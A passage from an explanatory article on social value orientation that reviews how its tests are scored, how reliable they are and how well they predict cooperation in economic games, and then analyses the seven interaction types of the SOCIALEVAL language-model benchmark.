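The two tests also use different cutoffs between individualists and prosocial people. Someone with a steady weight of 0.35 is prosocial on the Triple Dominance Measure, where the cutoff is 0.3, but individualistic on the slider.

### What the slider cannot register

Slider scores range from −16.26° to 61.39°, about a fifth of the circle. A sadist, who wants only to minimize the other's payoff, would give the same answers as a competitor, and both would score −16.26°. The most a person can give up on this test to hurt the other is 15 points, by choosing 85 for themselves and 15 for the other over 100 and 50. So the test cannot detect a willingness to give up a lot to harm others. Someone who wants the smallest total for both people may come out as an individualist. This matters little if such orientations are as rare as researchers believe, but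 researchers can't use the slider to check that. The same limit applies when they give the test to language models.

The slider measure is also vulnerable to careless answers. Bakker and Dijkstra (2021), in *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, found that it sorts random responses into the categories unevenly. The scoring formula may explain why. Someone who leaves every slider at its midpoint averages 80 for self and 62.5 for the other. The resulting angle, 22.6°, is almost exactly on the border between individualistic and prosocial. People who answer at random will mostly fall into one of those two categories, where they look like ordinary respondents. Researchers can screen out some of them by checking for contradictory preferences or by excluding people whose two averages are too close to 50.

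Nine optional items separate the two prosocial motives, joint gain and equality. Each item is a slider that passes through the point where both payoffs are equal. A person who wants equality stops at or near that point, while a person who wants joint gain goes to whichever end has the larger total. The researcher measures how far the person's answers fall from each ideal and combines the two distances into an index from 0 (equality) to 1 (joint gain). Murphy and colleagues calculated this index for 79 consistently prosocial people, whose scores varied widely. They reported that 54% were closer to equality, but also that the median was 0.571, which would put most people closer to joint gain, so it isn't clear which motive was more common.

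### Do people get the same result twice?

To compare the three tests, Murphy and colleagues recruited 56 people from various majors at a European university for three sessions, one week apart. Each session included two of the tests, so each test came up twice. After each session, a lottery picked four people, and the researchers paid each winner and another participant according to one of the winner's choices.

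| Test | People retested | Time between tests | Same category both times | Correlation of angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple Dominance | 46 | 1 week | 70% | none (no angle) |
| Ring | 44 | 2 weeks | 68% | 0.60 |
| Slider | 46 | 1 week | 89% | 0.92 |

The Ring Measure had a longer gap between sessions, but one extra week is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The slider answers were also more consistent. On the slider test, 98% of people gave answers that fit a single ranking of the orientations, so that someone who preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Only 55% of the same people did so on the Ring Measure. Any two of the tests put people in the same category between 67% and 75% of the time, about as often as the older tests gave the same result when people retook them.

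Later studies have not matched the correlation of 0.92, which the test's designers found in a small sample. *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures of personality* (Frei, Wehrli and colleagues, 2025) reviews the earlier retests. In Bakker and Dijkstra's study, 78% of people stayed in the same category after three months. Among 495 people in the Netherlands who took the slider monthly for half a year, correlations between months were 0.66 or higher.

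Frei and colleagues report the longest retest of the slider so far. They recruited 1,009 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and invited them back five times between 2015 and 2019. The correlation between people's ranks was 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four. The first two waves, a week apart, correlated at 0.79, so a good part of the instability seems to be short-term noise rather than lasting change. Between any two waves, 14% to 22% of people changed category. Some of these changes probably mean little, because a person at 22° needs to move only half a degree to be classified as prosocial.

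The same panel included two single-decision games. Decisions in a dictator game, where one person divides a sum and the other has no say, correlated at 0.45 over two years, and choices in a prisoner's dilemma at 0.33. The slider was more stable than either, perhaps partly because it averages six decisions. Personality questionnaires were even more stable in other research that Frei and colleagues cite. Agreeableness correlated at 0.68 over four years, and a questionnaire on dark personality traits reached 0.81. They conclude that the slider measures a behavioural tendency, which is narrower than a full personality trait.

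The six sliders differed in stability. The one from 50 and 100 to 85 and 15, where people choose between a generous split and a selfish one, had a four-year correlation of 0.55. The correlation was only 0.24 for the choice between altruistic and prosocial splits and 0.31 for the choice between individualistic and competitive ones. Frei and colleagues take this to mean that people are consistent in whether they consider others at all, but less consistent in how much. The explanation may instead be that most people answer the less stable sliders similarly, so small errors are enough to change how they rank relative to each other.

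### How common is each orientation?

Liu and colleagues made the largest comparison of the two popular tests, the Triple Dominance Measure and the slider. They used data from 8,021 people, mostly students, in 31 countries and regions who had taken both.

| | Triple Dominance | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| Individualistic | 32.4% | 41.6% |
| Competitive | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| People classified | 6,672 | 8,021 |

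On both tests, a slight majority of people are prosocial, and individualists are the second-largest group. Almost no one is classified as an altruist. The Triple Dominance Measure has no category for altruists, and in Frei and colleagues' panel only one person scored as one, in a single wave.

The share of competitors is five times as high on the Triple Dominance Measure as on the slider. Among people classified by both tests, 69.6% received the same label on each. Of the 913 people classified as competitors on the Triple Dominance Measure, 532 were individualists on the slider, 215 were prosocial and 166 were competitors. Most competitors on the slider (166 of 192) were also competitors on the Triple Dominance Measure.

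Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the choices the items offer. Every Triple Dominance item has a separate competitive option. Only items 1 and 2 of the slider distinguish a competitor from an individualist, because on the other four the split that puts the chooser furthest ahead also gives the chooser the most. The answers fit this explanation. On items 1 and 2, people whom the Triple Dominance Measure labelled competitive answered clearly differently from individualists. The two groups didn't differ significantly on items 3, 5 and 6, and differed only slightly on item 4.

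Competitors also have little room for error, because the lowest possible score is −16.26° and the boundary is at −12.04°. A person who answers five items as a perfect competitor but chooses the middle of item 2, with 93 for themselves and 33 for the other person, scores −11.8° and is classified as an individualist.

The Triple Dominance Measure might instead overcount competitors, since nine competitive options in a row could draw people into competing. Liu and colleagues take this possibility seriously and report that prosocial people and individualists answered more extremely on sliders with a competitive end. But the sliders they compared also differ in other ways. For instance, prosocial people were more generous on item 1 than on item 6, but a generous chooser gives up nothing on item 1 and up to 15 points on item 6.

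Other tasks provide better evidence that these competitors are a real group. Liu and colleagues also asked people to pick one of several products before someone else chose, for example one of three blue caps or the only orange one. Taking a blue cap leaves the other person a choice of colours. People labelled prosocial by the Triple Dominance Measure did this 68% of the time, compared with 59% for individualists and 51% for competitors. If the competitive label were mostly an accident of the test's format, competitors should have behaved like the other groups here. The slider therefore probably misses many competitors. It is still unclear why 215 people were competitive on one test and prosocial on the other, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the design of the items can't explain this.

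### Who is in the sample?

The mix of orientations varies a good deal between samples. On the Triple Dominance Measure, competitors made up 3.3% of the Swedish sample, almost a fifth of the American one and 31.0% of the South African one. These are student samples, so they don't show how common competitors are in each country. Agreement between the two tests was also lowest in South Africa, at 48%, which could mean that the competitive label is less reliable there.

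Students of different subjects at a single university can differ almost as much. Van Lange, Schippers and Balliet (2010), in *Who volunteers in psychology experiments?*, gave the Triple Dominance Measure to first-year students in Amsterdam:

| | Psychology | Economics |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 57% | 36% |
| Individualistic | 37% | 47% |
| Competitive | 6% | 17% |

When the students were then asked to sign up for paid experiments, about 40% of the prosocial students and individualists left their contact details, but only 12.5% of the competitors did. Laboratories that rely on volunteers, and especially on psychology students, may therefore underestimate how common competitors are.

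Van Lange and colleagues avoided some of these problems in the last study of their 1997 paper by giving a six-item version of the test to a representative sample of 1,728 Dutch adults. Of those they could classify, 71% were prosocial, 21% individualistic and 7.5% competitive. Women were more often prosocial than men (76% versus 68%).

### Siblings and age

In the 1997 paper, Van Lange and colleagues proposed that people learn their orientations through experience with others, beginning in childhood. In two of their studies, prosocial people described themselves as more secure in their relationships than individualists and competitors did. In another study, with 631 Dutch participants, prosocial people had more siblings.

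| Average number of | Prosocial | Individualistic | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings | 2.03 | 1.63 | 1.71 |
| Sisters | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Van Lange and colleagues' main explanation is that children in larger families have to share toys, space and their parents' attention, and so learn that cooperation works. But subtracting sisters from siblings leaves an average of 0.98 brothers for prosocial people, 0.89 for individualists and 0.95 for competitors, so nearly all of the difference is in sisters. If practice at sharing were the whole explanation, brothers should matter too. The researchers suggest that sisters may set a more prosocial example or take on more of a caring role, but call these ideas highly speculative. They also cite an earlier study of Anglo American and Mexican American children that found no link between cooperativeness and number of siblings.

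The representative Dutch sample showed a strong pattern by age:

| Age | Prosocial | Individualistic | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–29 | 56% | 31% | 13% |
| 30–44 | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| 45–59 | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| 60 and over | 82% | 15% | 3% |

The youngest group closely resembles the student samples in other studies, so students may be fairly typical of their age but not of adults in general. Van Lange and colleagues offer three explanations for the trend. People may discover over time that cooperation benefits them. Their circumstances may change, as children and junior colleagues come to depend on them. Or older people may have grown up in a more close-knit society and kept the orientation they learned there. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate the effects of ageing, which the first two explanations describe, from the difference between generations described in the third.

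Frei and colleagues followed the same people for four years. Older people scored slightly higher, by about 1° per decade of age, but individuals' scores fell by about 0.6° a year. If ageing alone made people more prosocial, their scores should have risen. However, repeated testing or events in those years could have caused the decline, so it doesn't rule out an effect of ageing. The age pattern also may not hold everywhere. Frei and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ehlert and colleagues of a representative sample in Austria, in which older people were less prosocial than younger ones.

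## How well does orientation predict what people do?

Knowing a person's orientation helps predict whether they will cooperate, but only modestly. *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, Parks and Joireman, 2009) combined earlier experiments and found an average correlation of 0.30 between orientation and cooperation, where 0 would mean orientation is no help and 1 would mean it predicts perfectly. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) later combined 770 studies of 51 personality traits in six kinds of game. Its average correlation for orientation, from 248 samples and 42,779 people, was 0.26.

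Suppose half the players are prosocial, half are proself, and half of all players cooperate. With a correlation of 0.26, 63% of prosocial players and 37% of proself players would cooperate. Someone who guessed from orientation alone would be right 63 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. Orientation would account for about 7% of the variation in behaviour.

The correlations found in individual studies also vary widely around the average. Thielmann and colleagues estimate that in a new study the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.53.

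Even so, no other trait in the analysis was a better predictor. Guilt proneness came next at 0.22, followed by honesty-humility, a tendency to be fair and sincere, at 0.20. Extraversion, conscientiousness and self-control had almost no predictive value.

People's past behaviour isn't always a much better guide than SVO. In Frei and colleagues' panel, people's choices in a prisoner's dilemma had a correlation of only 0.33 with their choices two years later, while SVO's average correlation with behaviour in social dilemmas is 0.28. But other research that Thielmann and colleagues cite found correlations of 0.70 to 0.80 when people repeated the same game, so inconsistent choices can explain only part of SVO's weak correlation with behaviour.

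### Which games reveal an orientation?

The correlation depends heavily on what the person has to decide:

| Game and role | Decision | Correlation with SVO | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | how much of a multiplied gift to return | 0.40 | 6 |
| Dictator game | how much to give someone who has no say | 0.32 | 37 |
| Social dilemmas | whether, or how much, to cooperate | 0.28 | 182 |
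| Trust game, first player | how much to send, with no guarantee of a return | 0.27 | 15 |
| Ultimatum game, first player | how much to offer someone who can refuse | 0.24 | 24 |
| Ultimatum game, second player | whether to accept the offer | −0.03 | 25 |

Thielmann and colleagues argue that orientation matters most when a person can exploit someone else. The second player in an ultimatum game has no such opportunity. The first player has some opportunity, but even a selfish first player must offer enough to avoid a refusal, so selfish and generous players make more similar offers.

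The earlier formulas may also help explain the last row. Suppose the first player offers 2 points out of 10. An individualist accepts because 2 is better than nothing, and a prosocial person who wants the largest total also accepts. A competitor refuses, preferring a tie at 0 to being 6 points behind, and a prosocial person who cares mainly about equality also refuses. The prosocial group and the combined group of individualists and competitors therefore each contain people who accept and people who refuse.

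### Is the test too much like the games?

People divide points in SVO tests and in many of the games the tests are supposed to predict. Thielmann and colleagues warn that this resemblance probably accounts for some of SVO's lead over other traits.

Some older studies had even more overlap because they classified people by asking them to choose a cooperative or competitive goal in the dilemma itself. *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues, 2018) left 15 such studies out of its main analysis of how much cooperation people expect from others. Including them would have widened the gap in expectations between prosocial and proself people from 0.41 to 0.64 standard deviations.

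But the resemblance between SVO tests and the games can't fully explain why SVO predicts behaviour in them. The dictator game is almost the same task as an SVO test, yet SVO predicts it only slightly better than it predicts social dilemmas (0.32 against 0.28). Honesty-humility also predicts behaviour across the games, although it is measured with a questionnaire in which people describe themselves rather than divide points.

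Another worry is that studies using imaginary points overstate the link between orientation and behaviour, because generosity costs participants no money. Balliet and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 when participants were not paid and 0.23 when they were. Thielmann and colleagues compared 169 samples with real incentives and 53 without, and found no reliable difference for SVO after accounting for the type of game, group size and repetition. Their comparison is larger and probably the better guide. Even if the earlier one is right, orientation still predicts behaviour when money is at stake.

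### What people expect from others

Prosocial people also expect more cooperation from others than proself people do. Pletzer and colleagues combined 33 studies with 4,793 participants and found a difference of 0.41 standard deviations. With a difference that size, a randomly chosen prosocial person would expect more cooperation than a randomly chosen proself person about 61% of the time. One check for unpublished results reduced the difference to 0.30, though others found little sign of a problem. Individualists and competitors had similar expectations to each other.

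People who know nothing about a partner probably use themselves as a guide to what the partner will do. If so, orientation could affect cooperation both directly, through what people want, and indirectly, through what they expect from their partner.

Pletzer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between orientation and cooperation. Among people with the same expectations of how much others would cooperate, the correlation was 0.20. Expectations accounted for the remaining 0.12, a little over a third of the total. Expectations correlated with cooperation at 0.63, about twice as strongly as orientation did.

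These calculations can't establish causation, because the same correlations could also arise if people first decided to cooperate and then justified it by expecting others to cooperate. Pletzer and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the decision comes first. Experiments that raised people's expectations also raised cooperation, and in an earlier analysis of 104 studies, the correlation was the same whether researchers asked about expectations before or after the choice.

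There is also good evidence that orientation affects cooperation directly. *Does Social Value Orientation Theory Apply to Social Relations?* (Lewis and Willer, 2017) describes an experiment by Simpson in which participants played a prisoner's dilemma after learning that the other player had cooperated. Prosocial people still cooperated more often, even though no one had to guess what the other player would do.

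Dean Pruitt and Melvin Kimmel proposed in 1977 that cooperation requires both a cooperative goal and an expectation that the other person will cooperate. On this view, expectations should affect cooperation among prosocial people but not among proself people, who would exploit a cooperative partner. A 2010 study by Boone and colleagues found that pattern. But across ten studies, Pletzer and colleagues found strong correlations between expectations and cooperation in both groups (0.68 for prosocial people and 0.58 for proself people). The difference was not statistically significant, although ten studies may be too few to detect a modest one.

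This is less surprising given that the label "proself" covers people with some concern for others as well as those with none. The earlier calculations showed that a slight dislike of unequal outcomes can be enough to make such a person return cooperation. An SVO test may classify them as an individualist, but what they do still depends on what they expect from the other player.

### When incentives change

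Researchers often describe the conflict in a prisoner's dilemma with a number called the K index:

K = (payoff if both cooperate − payoff if both defect) / (payoff for defecting alone − payoff for cooperating alone)

For Ann and Ben, this is (3 − 2)/(4 − 1), or one third. A lower K means a stronger conflict between self-interest and the common good. In games that split into separate gifts and costs, as theirs does, cooperating becomes worthwhile when the weight a player puts on the other's payoff exceeds (1 − K)/(1 + K). This threshold is 0.67 when K is 0.2, 0.5 in Ann and Ben's game, and 0.33 when K is 0.5.

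Thielmann and colleagues found that SVO predicted cooperation better when the conflict was stronger, possibly because people must then put more weight on the other's payoff to cooperate. Someone with a weight of 0.4 cooperates when K is 0.5 but not when it is 0.2, while someone who values both payoffs equally cooperates in both games. When the conflict is weaker, more people with a mild concern for others cooperate, so their behaviour is more like that of strongly prosocial people.

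Repetition can give even a completely selfish player a reason to cooperate. Suppose Ann plays ten rounds against a partner who uses tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying her previous move. If she always cooperates, she gets 30. If she always defects, she gets 22, with 4 from the first round and 2 from each of the other nine. A competitor may still prefer to defect, because always defecting beats the partner 22 to 19, while always cooperating produces a tie.

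Kuhlman and Marshello found a similar pattern in a 1975 experiment that Pletzer and colleagues describe. Prosocial people cooperated unless their partner consistently defected. Individualists cooperated only with a tit-for-tat partner, and competitors defected whatever the partner did. The right incentives can therefore make individualists behave like prosocial people without changing what they want.

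Balliet and colleagues did not find that orientation predicts behaviour better in single-round games than in repeated ones, though they had expected it to. In a repeated game, individualists can benefit from cooperating if their partners later cooperate in return, which can't happen in a single round. But repetition alone may not give them enough reason to cooperate if partners don't reliably reciprocate.

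### The Centipede game

In the Centipede game, two players take turns choosing to stop or go, and both can see every earlier move. Stopping ends the game and pays both players. Going raises the total payoff but leaves the player who moved worse off if the other one stops next.

In a linear version, each "go" costs the mover a fixed amount and gives the other player a larger fixed amount. In an exponential version, each "go" doubles the total. Pulford, Krockow and colleagues (2016), in *Social Value Induction and Cooperation in the Centipede Game*, used an exponential version with eight turns. Its last three possible endings are:

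| Ending | Player A gets | Player B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A stops on turn 7 | 96 | 32 |
| B stops on turn 8 | 64 | 192 |
| Nobody stops | 384 | 128 |

On turn 8, a selfish B stops, because 192 is more than 128. A can foresee this, so on turn 7 a selfish A stops and takes 96 instead of 64. B can foresee that and stops on turn 6. Repeating this reasoning, called backward induction, leads A to stop on the first turn, when both players get very little. Real players almost never stop that early. Only about 1% of games in Pulford and colleagues' experiments ended on the first turn.

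Orientation changes the reasoning at its last step. If B continues at turn 8, B gives up 64 and A gains 320, so B should continue if B values A's payoff more than a fifth as much as B's own. If A thinks B might continue, A has a reason to continue too. But even a selfish player will continue for a while if they expect the other to do the same and hope to stop just before them. Continuing early in the game is therefore weak evidence of concern for the other player.

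### Do uninstructed players compete?

Pulford and colleagues used this game to find out what motivates people when nobody suggests a goal. In the first experiment, 60 students played 20 rounds with changing, anonymous partners. One group was reminded that the players' decisions would determine "who wins", another was reminded that the decisions would determine how many points "you both earn", and a third got no reminder. The second experiment, with 114 students and employees, added a group whose reminder mentioned only their own earnings.

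| Reminder | Average ending, first experiment | Average ending, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What both players earn | 5.85 | 6.30 |
| Who wins | 5.35 | 5.98 |
| What you earn yourself | not used | 6.72 |
| None | 4.90 | 6.32 |

These figures are the average turn on which games ended, where 9 means nobody stopped. Pulford and colleagues conclude that people without a reminder behave more like competitors than individualists, contrary to the usual assumption in game theory.

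The evidence for this is mixed. In the first experiment, people who got no reminder stopped even earlier than those in the competitive group. However, the ten people in each session got the same instructions and played one another, so the experiment had only about two independent groups per reminder. Some participants also doubted that the cash prizes were real.

In the second experiment, the researchers showed participants wads of banknotes. This time, the group without a reminder had almost the same average as the cooperative group, and its average did not differ significantly from any other group's. Its resemblance to the competitive group is based on how play changed over the 20 rounds. Neither of those two groups showed a trend, while the individualistic group started out very cooperative and gradually became less so. This is weak evidence for a claim about what people want by default.

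The second experiment shows that a selfish goal can prolong cooperation. People reminded of their own earnings kept the game going longest on average, and significantly longer than those reminded of winning.

Participants in the second experiment also took the Triple Dominance Measure after playing. Cooperative scores were the strongest predictor of how late a person's games ended, stronger than the reminders. In three of the four groups, people with more individualistic scores were also more likely to be the one who stopped. This fits with the effect of the selfish reminder, since a player can keep a game going for a long time and still try to stop first.

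### Trait or situation?

Psychologists came to treat SVO mainly as a stable personality trait only after the early research. In their 1968 experiment, Messick and McClintock called the other player a "partner" or an "opponent" and displayed the scores in different ways to see how this changed people's motives. When McClintock set out a theory in 1972, he raised individual differences only in the last of his six propositions.

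In *Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2015), Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel tested how far a stable motive carries over from one game to another. They had 219 Belgian psychology students play eight games that set self-interest against concern for others. If the same inner conflict governed behaviour in all eight, people who cooperated in one game should have tended to cooperate in the rest, and SVO should have helped explain why. The results only partly supported these predictions. Thielmann and colleagues, citing this study among others, put the typical correlation between a person's behaviour in different games at around 0.40. With a correlation this low, no general measure of orientation can be expected to predict behaviour well in every game.

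Lewis and Willer tested negotiation, where orientation may have even less influence. Pairs of students traded offers on how to split 37 points and got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers used a bargaining model that assumed each side weighs its hope of a better deal against the risk of no deal, and that prosocial people want both joint gain and equality. The model predicted that a prosocial person facing a proself one would get 11.75 points, but prosocial people got 18.56, almost exactly half.

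The researchers then gave some players more power. In one network, a central player could trade with only one of three others per round, so the others had to compete for the deal. Prosocial players in the centre took 25.0 points on average, against 27.7 for proself players, although a prosocial player would be expected to insist on an equal split. In a line of four players, where the middle two had a smaller advantage, prosocial middle players averaged 18.9 points and proself ones 19.7.

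Lewis and Willer conclude that the two types behave indistinguishably in exchange relations. Their results clearly contradict the large differences the model predicted, but they don't rule out the modest effect found elsewhere. Neither difference in the unequal networks was statistically significant, but both were in the expected direction and correspond to correlations of about 0.27 and 0.33, as large as the average in the meta-analyses. With 34 networks of the first kind and 22 of the second, the experiment was too small to detect such an effect reliably.

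The results do show that a situation can strongly affect everyone. A prosocial player in the centre could take most of the points by accepting the best offer, but had to turn down good offers to reach an equal split. Power can work differently when a player has to decide how much to give. Lewis and Willer describe a 2015 experiment by Harrell and Simpson in which some players became leaders who could punish others in their group. Prosocial leaders contributed more than before and individualistic leaders contributed less, though the two types punished equally often.

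A situation can change how much people cooperate on average without changing which people cooperate more. For example, prosocial and proself players in the centre of the network both took more than half, although the proself players took slightly more. Knowing the rules may be more useful than knowing the members' orientations for predicting how much a particular group will cooperate. Orientation is more useful for predicting differences between people who face the same rules.

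### Outside the laboratory

Pletzer and colleagues cite studies in which prosocial people gave more to good causes, volunteered more, were more helpful at work and more often behaved in environmentally friendly ways. Other studies linked orientation to commuting preferences. These findings partly answer the objection that SVO tests only predict behaviour in similar games, since giving to charity or choosing how to travel looks very different from dividing points with a stranger. But they don't show that orientation causes the behaviour, and the correlations found in games don't measure how strong the link is in daily life.

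Evidence from shared resources is especially limited. In *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, Pedrazzini, Gurtner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 135 papers, 102 of them experimental. They note that researchers have rarely run social dilemma experiments in communities that actually manage a resource together. They also identify personal values, personality and trust as influences on cooperation, along with incentives, communication, social norms and anonymity.

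In the Swiss village of Törbel, an association founded in 1483 regulates the shared land. Villagers may send only as many cows to the meadow as they can feed through the winter, and elected officials fine those who break the rules. The fines give individualists a selfish reason to comply. They can also encourage prosocial villagers to cooperate by reassuring them that others will do their part.

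## How do self-interest and altruism yield seven types of interaction?

SVO tests classify people, while a newer scheme applies similar labels to whole social situations, including those in which someone tries to make another person worse off. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) devised the scheme for *SOCIALEVAL*, a benchmark, or standard set of tasks, for comparing language models. They hired screenwriters to write 153 branching stories. In each story, a language model plays the protagonist and chooses what to say at the turning points to reach a goal, such as escaping a bully. Every story belongs to one of seven types.

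### Two scores and nine pairs

Each type is a pair of scores. Chen and colleagues define self-interest as the desire to pursue personal gains, and altruism as the desire to prioritise others' interests. Both scores have three possible values:

| Score | Self-interest | Altruism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | strongly pursuing one's own interests | strongly prioritising others' interests |
| 0 | balancing one's own and others' interests | balancing one's own and others' interests |
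| −1 | sacrificing one's own interests | neglecting others' interests |

Combining them gives nine pairs. The descriptions below shorten Chen and colleagues' own.

| Self-interest, altruism | Type | What people do | Group | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Cooperation | put both sides' interests first and seek a result that benefits both | prosocial | 25 |
| 1, 0 | Negotiation | put their own interests first and bargain for the best result they can get | prosocial | 29 |
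| 0, 1 | Assistance | value others' interests and offer help | prosocial | 26 |
| −1, 1 | Altruism | sacrifice their own interests to support others | prosocial | 26 |
| 1, −1 | Competition | put their own interests first, harm others' interests and compete | proself | 27 |
| 0, −1 | Induction | influence others' behaviour to make them bear a loss | antisocial | 10 |
| −1, −1 | Conflict | disregard both sides' interests and act destructively | antisocial | 10 |
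| 0, 0 | Chitchat | (dropped) | none | 0 |
| −1, 0 | Withdrawal | (dropped) | none | 0 |

Chen and colleagues dropped chitchat because it has no clear social goal, and the benchmark scores models on whether they reach one. They dropped withdrawal because it is rare. Their appendix table's caption gives the excluded pairs as (0, 0) and (0, −1) instead. That must be a mistake, since the same table lists (0, −1) as induction and the benchmark contains ten induction stories.

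The table sorts the types into groups by an unstated rule. A type is prosocial if its altruism score is 0 or 1. If the altruism score is −1, the type is proself when self-interest is 1 and antisocial otherwise. Proself and antisocial stories can therefore both involve harm to others, but they differ in whether the person doing the harm is strongly pursuing a gain.

### What counts as induction?

"Induction" here is closer to "inducement" and is unrelated to the backward induction that players use in the Centipede game. Chen and colleagues' definition requires that the loss come about through something the victim does, and that causing it be the aim. If Ann talks Ben into a bad investment because she wants him to lose money, that is induction. Stealing his money is not, because Ben's own behaviour plays no part in the loss. Honest advice that turns out badly isn't either, because the loss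 was not the aim.

The project's code page, thu-coai's *SocialEval*, gives a looser definition, in which people "influence others to their detriment". It leaves out the aim, so it would also cover a careless adviser who meant no harm. The stricter definition better suits a scheme about desires.

Neither version requires deception. Ann could lie to Ben, but she could also dare him or flatter him into a mistake.

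Fraud is hard to classify. A swindler who talks Ben out of his savings fits the description of induction, because he influences Ben's behaviour and makes him bear a loss. But the swindler does it to get rich, so his self-interest score is 1, and the pair (1, −1) is competition. If the type is determined by the scores, induction covers only people who cause a loss without much to gain from it, perhaps out of spite or for amusement.

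### Two colleagues and one promotion

Suppose Ann and Ben work for the same firm, which has one promotion to offer.

| Type | What Ann does |
|---|---|
| Cooperation (1, 1) | She wants the post and wants Ben to do well too. She suggests a plan to their manager in which one of them takes the post and the other runs a new project. |
| Negotiation (1, 0) | She wants the post. She offers to work Ben's weekend shifts for a year if he doesn't apply, and would offer less if he would accept less. |
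| Competition (1, −1) | She wants the post and tells the manager about deadlines that Ben has missed. |
| Assistance (0, 1) | She isn't applying. She helps Ben rehearse for his interview. |
| Induction (0, −1) | She isn't applying. She convinces Ben that the job would make him miserable, so that he will miss out on it. |
| Altruism (−1, 1) | She wants the post and is the favourite, but pulls out because Ben needs the money more. |
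| Conflict (−1, −1) | She starts a public row with Ben that ruins both their chances. |

Ann might also pull out because she is tired of office politics and doesn't care who gets the post. That would be withdrawal, which differs from altruism here only in her reasons, since the result for both of them is the same.

The promotion example yields all seven types only if some of the facts change. Ann is a candidate in some rows but not in others, and the cooperative plan needs a second prize, the new project. If both of them want the post, one of them must get it and nothing else is at stake, then one person's gain is always the other's loss. The only possible results are then (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so Ann cannot cooperate, however cooperative her orientation is.

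Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Arena*, choose situation and motive separately when they create scenarios for another benchmark. They draw one option from each of six lists. One list covers the structure of interests, which can be zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), negative-sum or positive-sum. Another covers the need at stake, such as safety, belonging or esteem. A writer can therefore put people with the same need in a contest or a joint venture. But these lists can't replace the seven types, because knowing that Ann wants esteem doesn't tell us how she weighs Ben's interests.

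### The types on the SVO circle

If the self-interest and altruism scores are weights on one's own and the other's payoff, every pair of scores except (0, 0) points in one of the eight directions on the SVO circle.

| Type | Angle | Name on the circle | Group in the seven-type scheme | Group in the psychological theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 0° | Individualistic | prosocial | proself |
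| Cooperation | 45° | Prosocial | prosocial | prosocial |
| Assistance | 90° | Altruistic | prosocial | prosocial |
| Altruism | 135° | Martyr | prosocial | none |
| Withdrawal | 180° | Masochistic | dropped | none |
| Conflict | 225° | Sadomasochistic | antisocial | none |
| Induction | 270° | Sadistic | antisocial | none |
| Competition | 315° | Competitive | proself | proself |

The match holds only for direction. The nine pairs form a square, so (1, 1) lies further from the centre than (1, 0). MacCoun and Polcz point out that a circular model instead assumes the same maximum length in every direction. Having two 1s therefore doesn't make cooperation a stronger orientation than assistance.

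Negotiation is the most serious mismatch. The seven-type scheme counts it as prosocial, but it points in the same direction as the individualist, whom psychologists call proself. If individualists count as negotiators, about 97% of the people in Liu and colleagues' Slider Measure data would be prosocial in the seven-type sense, so the label would not be much use for telling people apart.

The label still has some merit, because even a thoroughly selfish negotiation can leave both parties better off. Each needs the other's consent, so each normally has to offer a deal that the other prefers to no deal. This is true of voluntary exchange whatever the parties want. In Lewis and Willer's bargaining experiments, prosocial and proself people reached fairly similar deals, so negotiating reveals little about a person's orientation.

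The scheme's "altruism" also has a different meaning from the psychological one. On the circle, an altruist gives no weight to their own payoff, which matches the scheme's pair for assistance. The scheme's pair for altruism matches the martyr, who gives their own payoff a negative weight. If the other person gets 4 either way, a martyr offered 3 or 1 for themselves takes 1, though the sacrifice helps nobody. Ann, in the promotion example, gives up the post because that is the only way for Ben to get it, and she would presumably be glad to take a second post if one opened up. Her −1 is a loss she accepts to help Ben, not one she wants for its own sake as a martyr would.

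Induction matches the sadistic direction, 270°, more closely. Someone who influences Ben purely to make him lose, with no stake of their own, wants the least for the other person. But the circle leaves out the method. A sadist could also make Ben lose by smashing his car, which doesn't fit the description of induction because it doesn't influence his behaviour.

### Does 0 mean indifference or balance?

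The types fit on the circle only if a score of 0 means no weight. Chen and colleagues instead define 0, on both scores, as balancing one's own interests with others'. Balance is a relation between the two interests, so a person can't have it on one score and lack it on the other. Yet four of the nine pairs have exactly one 0. Assistance, for example, would require people to balance the two sides' interests while strongly prioritising one of them, and induction would require them to balance both sides' interests while neglecting the other side's.

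The difference affects what people choose. In the points example from the Triple Dominance Measure, a negotiator who is indifferent to others takes 540 and leaves 280, while one who gives both sides equal weight chooses 480 each. The second is clearly prosocial in the psychological sense and the first is not, so the group label depends on which weighting is meant, and the definitions don't settle that.

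Chen and colleagues' descriptions of the types mostly fit reading 0 as indifference. Their negotiators put their own interests first and try to secure their best outcome, which doesn't sound like seeking a balance. "Chitchat" also naturally describes a conversation in which neither side has much at stake. If 0 meant balance, (0, 0) would better describe two flatmates dividing the rent fairly, who do have a goal, than two people chatting.

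*PIVOTSBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI models judge relationships between people, defines the middle of the scale more fully. A 0 for cooperative versus competitive stance means that people neither help nor hinder each other. The definition also gives raters visible signs to look for, such as sharing little information and keeping to one's own pace, although its heading, "neutral/mixed", still combines two ideas.

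The scheme also doesn't specify how strong a concern has to be before it stops counting as 0. Chen and colleagues reserve a score of 1 for a "strong" concern but give no cutoff. A person who values another's payoff at 0.4 of their own, for example, is neither indifferent to it nor weighting it equally, and falls somewhere between negotiation and cooperation.

### Does −1 mean neglect or harm?

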